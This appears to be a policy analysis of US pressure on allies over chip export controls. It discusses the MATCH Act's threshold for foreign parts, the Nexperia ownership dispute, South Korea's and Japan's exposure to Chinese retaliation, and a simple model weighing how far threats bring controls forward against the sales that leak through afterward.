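Whether a company gains by replacing American parts depends on the rule it wants to escape. Under the usual 25 percent threshold, the maker of a $10 million machine with $3 million of controlled American parts could escape US authority by replacing $500,000 worth of them. Under the House versions of the MATCH Act, it would have to replace all $3 million and also find control chips made in a plant that uses no American tools.

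The stricter rule therefore removes the reward for a small redesign but creates a large one for removing American technology entirely. ASML is unlikely to manage that soon. In *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, Suri (2026) expects that designing out American technology would be "extremely challenging" for the company. The risk that companies will do so is probably greater for simpler tools and for new products, where engineers can choose suppliers before they settle the design.

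The ownership rule created a similar incentive to change shareholders. Nexperia's European managers had wanted to bring in a Western investor and eventually list the company on a stock exchange, but Zhang refused. *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that Zhang also resisted changes that would have let Nexperia qualify as a fully Dutch company and avoid the new American restrictions.

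Nexperia's Chinese unit then began reducing its dependence on Europe, as Washington fears partners might do with the United States. According to Yicai Global, the unit started looking for other sources of wafers in late 2025 and has gradually rebuilt its supply chain in China. Karremans had justified the order as a way to preserve mutual dependence between Europe and China. When a member of parliament asked how long China would need to replace the European wafers, he declined to answer in public.

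### Unequal exposure to China

South Korea has the most at stake in China. Chips made up 20 percent of its exports in about 2023, and China bought 60 percent of those chips, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund. Chip sales to China were therefore worth about 12 percent of all South Korean exports. Samsung's Xi'an plant had 15 percent of the world's capacity for NAND memory, and SK Hynix's Wuxi plant had 13 percent for DRAM.

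Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China now need yearly permission from both Beijing and Washington. In December 2025 China began requiring chip plants to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. CSIS reports that the two companies received one-year waivers to keep importing foreign DUV machines. Beijing could decline to renew the waivers if Seoul tightened its controls, and Washington could withhold its licences if Seoul did not tighten them.

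Japan depends more on Chinese materials. *US, Japan race to secure chip-grade minerals as China curbs exports* (Pao, 2026) describes how China's mineral controls strained Japanese and American manufacturers for much of 2026 through new licensing rules, longer waits and higher costs. In April 2026, Beijing also broadened its legal basis for retaliation by issuing supply-chain regulations that combine its export controls and anti-sanctions laws in one framework.

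CSIS links China's mineral controls on Japan to a wider foreign-policy dispute, and its restrictions on Nexperia followed the Dutch order, so neither was simply a punishment for joining chip controls. But both give other governments an idea of how much harm retaliation could do. The United States faces Chinese mineral controls too, but it can trade concessions directly with Beijing, as it did when it suspended the ownership rule. The Netherlands had much less to offer. Laurens Dassen, a Dutch member of parliament, warned that European countries acting separately risked being crushed between China and the United States.

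This channel has the best evidence of the four. It also makes American pressure hard to separate from Chinese pressure, since a partner may resist an American demand mainly because it fears Beijing's response. In that case, offers of minerals or compensation would help more than a softer tone from Washington.

### The case for pressure

Supporters of pressure reply that voluntary cooperation leaves gaps that China uses. Suri writes that Chinese foundries without EUV machines use immersion DUV instead, exposing each layer several times to print finer patterns. This is slow and expensive, but state support helps SMIC pay for it, and a large volume of adequate chips can make up for some of the lost performance. Chinese companies also split production of advanced chips across several sites to get around controls on particular plants. They can install and maintain more machines each year that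 the partners' controls are not fully aligned.

The Alliance for Securing Democracy found that unilateral American measures could push partners to act. South Korea complained at first about American subsidies and export controls, but by about 2023 the two governments had working groups on export controls and on a long-term exit for South Korean plants in China. The United States had also granted waivers for those plants, so this cooperation came from concessions as well as pressure.

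The Nexperia case could even support this view. American officials said in June 2025 that Zhang would have to go, and a Dutch court suspended him less than four months later. But if American pressure helped bring about the suspension, it is also partly to blame for the shortages that followed.

The case for pressuring partners is strongest for lithography equipment, for which China has no substitute. It is weaker for servicing, where neither the 2024 threat nor years of ordinary diplomacy closed the gap between partners' controls. That suggests full alignment is hard to get by either method.

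### What sales, testimony and polls can show

The sharp fall in China's share of ASML's revenue since the 2024 threat is weak evidence that pressure works. Chinese customers stockpile equipment before a rule takes effect and buy less afterwards, so part of the fall would have happened anyway. The share also depends on how much other customers buy. It fell from 27 percent in 2025 to about 20 percent in 2026, but if ASML's total revenue grew by 35 percent over that time, its sales in China stayed about the same.

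A better test would compare Dutch exports of the machines covered by the September 2024 rule with exports of similar machines outside it, much as Makioka and Zhang did for Japan's chip materials. That could show what the rule achieved, but not whether the American threat led to the rule.

Officials' testimony can understate or exaggerate American pressure. Karremans had good reason to deny such pressure while negotiating with Beijing, which accused him of yielding to it. Japan may instead have used American pressure as cover, as Suzuki suggested.

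The Alliance for Securing Democracy cites a survey in which 91 percent of South Koreans preferred to align with the United States over China, but the survey predates Washington's 2025 decision to end the standing permissions for South Korean plants. People can also prefer the United States to China and still distrust American promises about chip supplies. A more informative survey would ask the same question about those promises before and after a threat, in countries that Washington had threatened and in others that it had not.

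A simple calculation shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose a threat brings a control forward by m months, and the control blocks sales worth S a month. Resentment then makes the partner less careful, and extra sales worth L a month slip through for n months. The threat reduces total sales only if:

m × S > n × L

If the threat brings the control forward by nine months (m) and the control blocks $500 million a month (S), the gain is $4.5 billion. A leak of $100 million a month (L) would cancel that gain in 45 months. Trade data can provide a rough value for S. Nobody can observe m, because it depends on when the partner would have acted without the threat, and estimating L requires a guess at how well the partner would have cooperated without it.

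Comparing cases does not solve this problem. Washington tends to make threats after persuasion has failed, so it threatens partners on the issues where they are least willing to change position. This makes threats look less effective than they are. But observers can also credit threats with decisions that partners would have made anyway.
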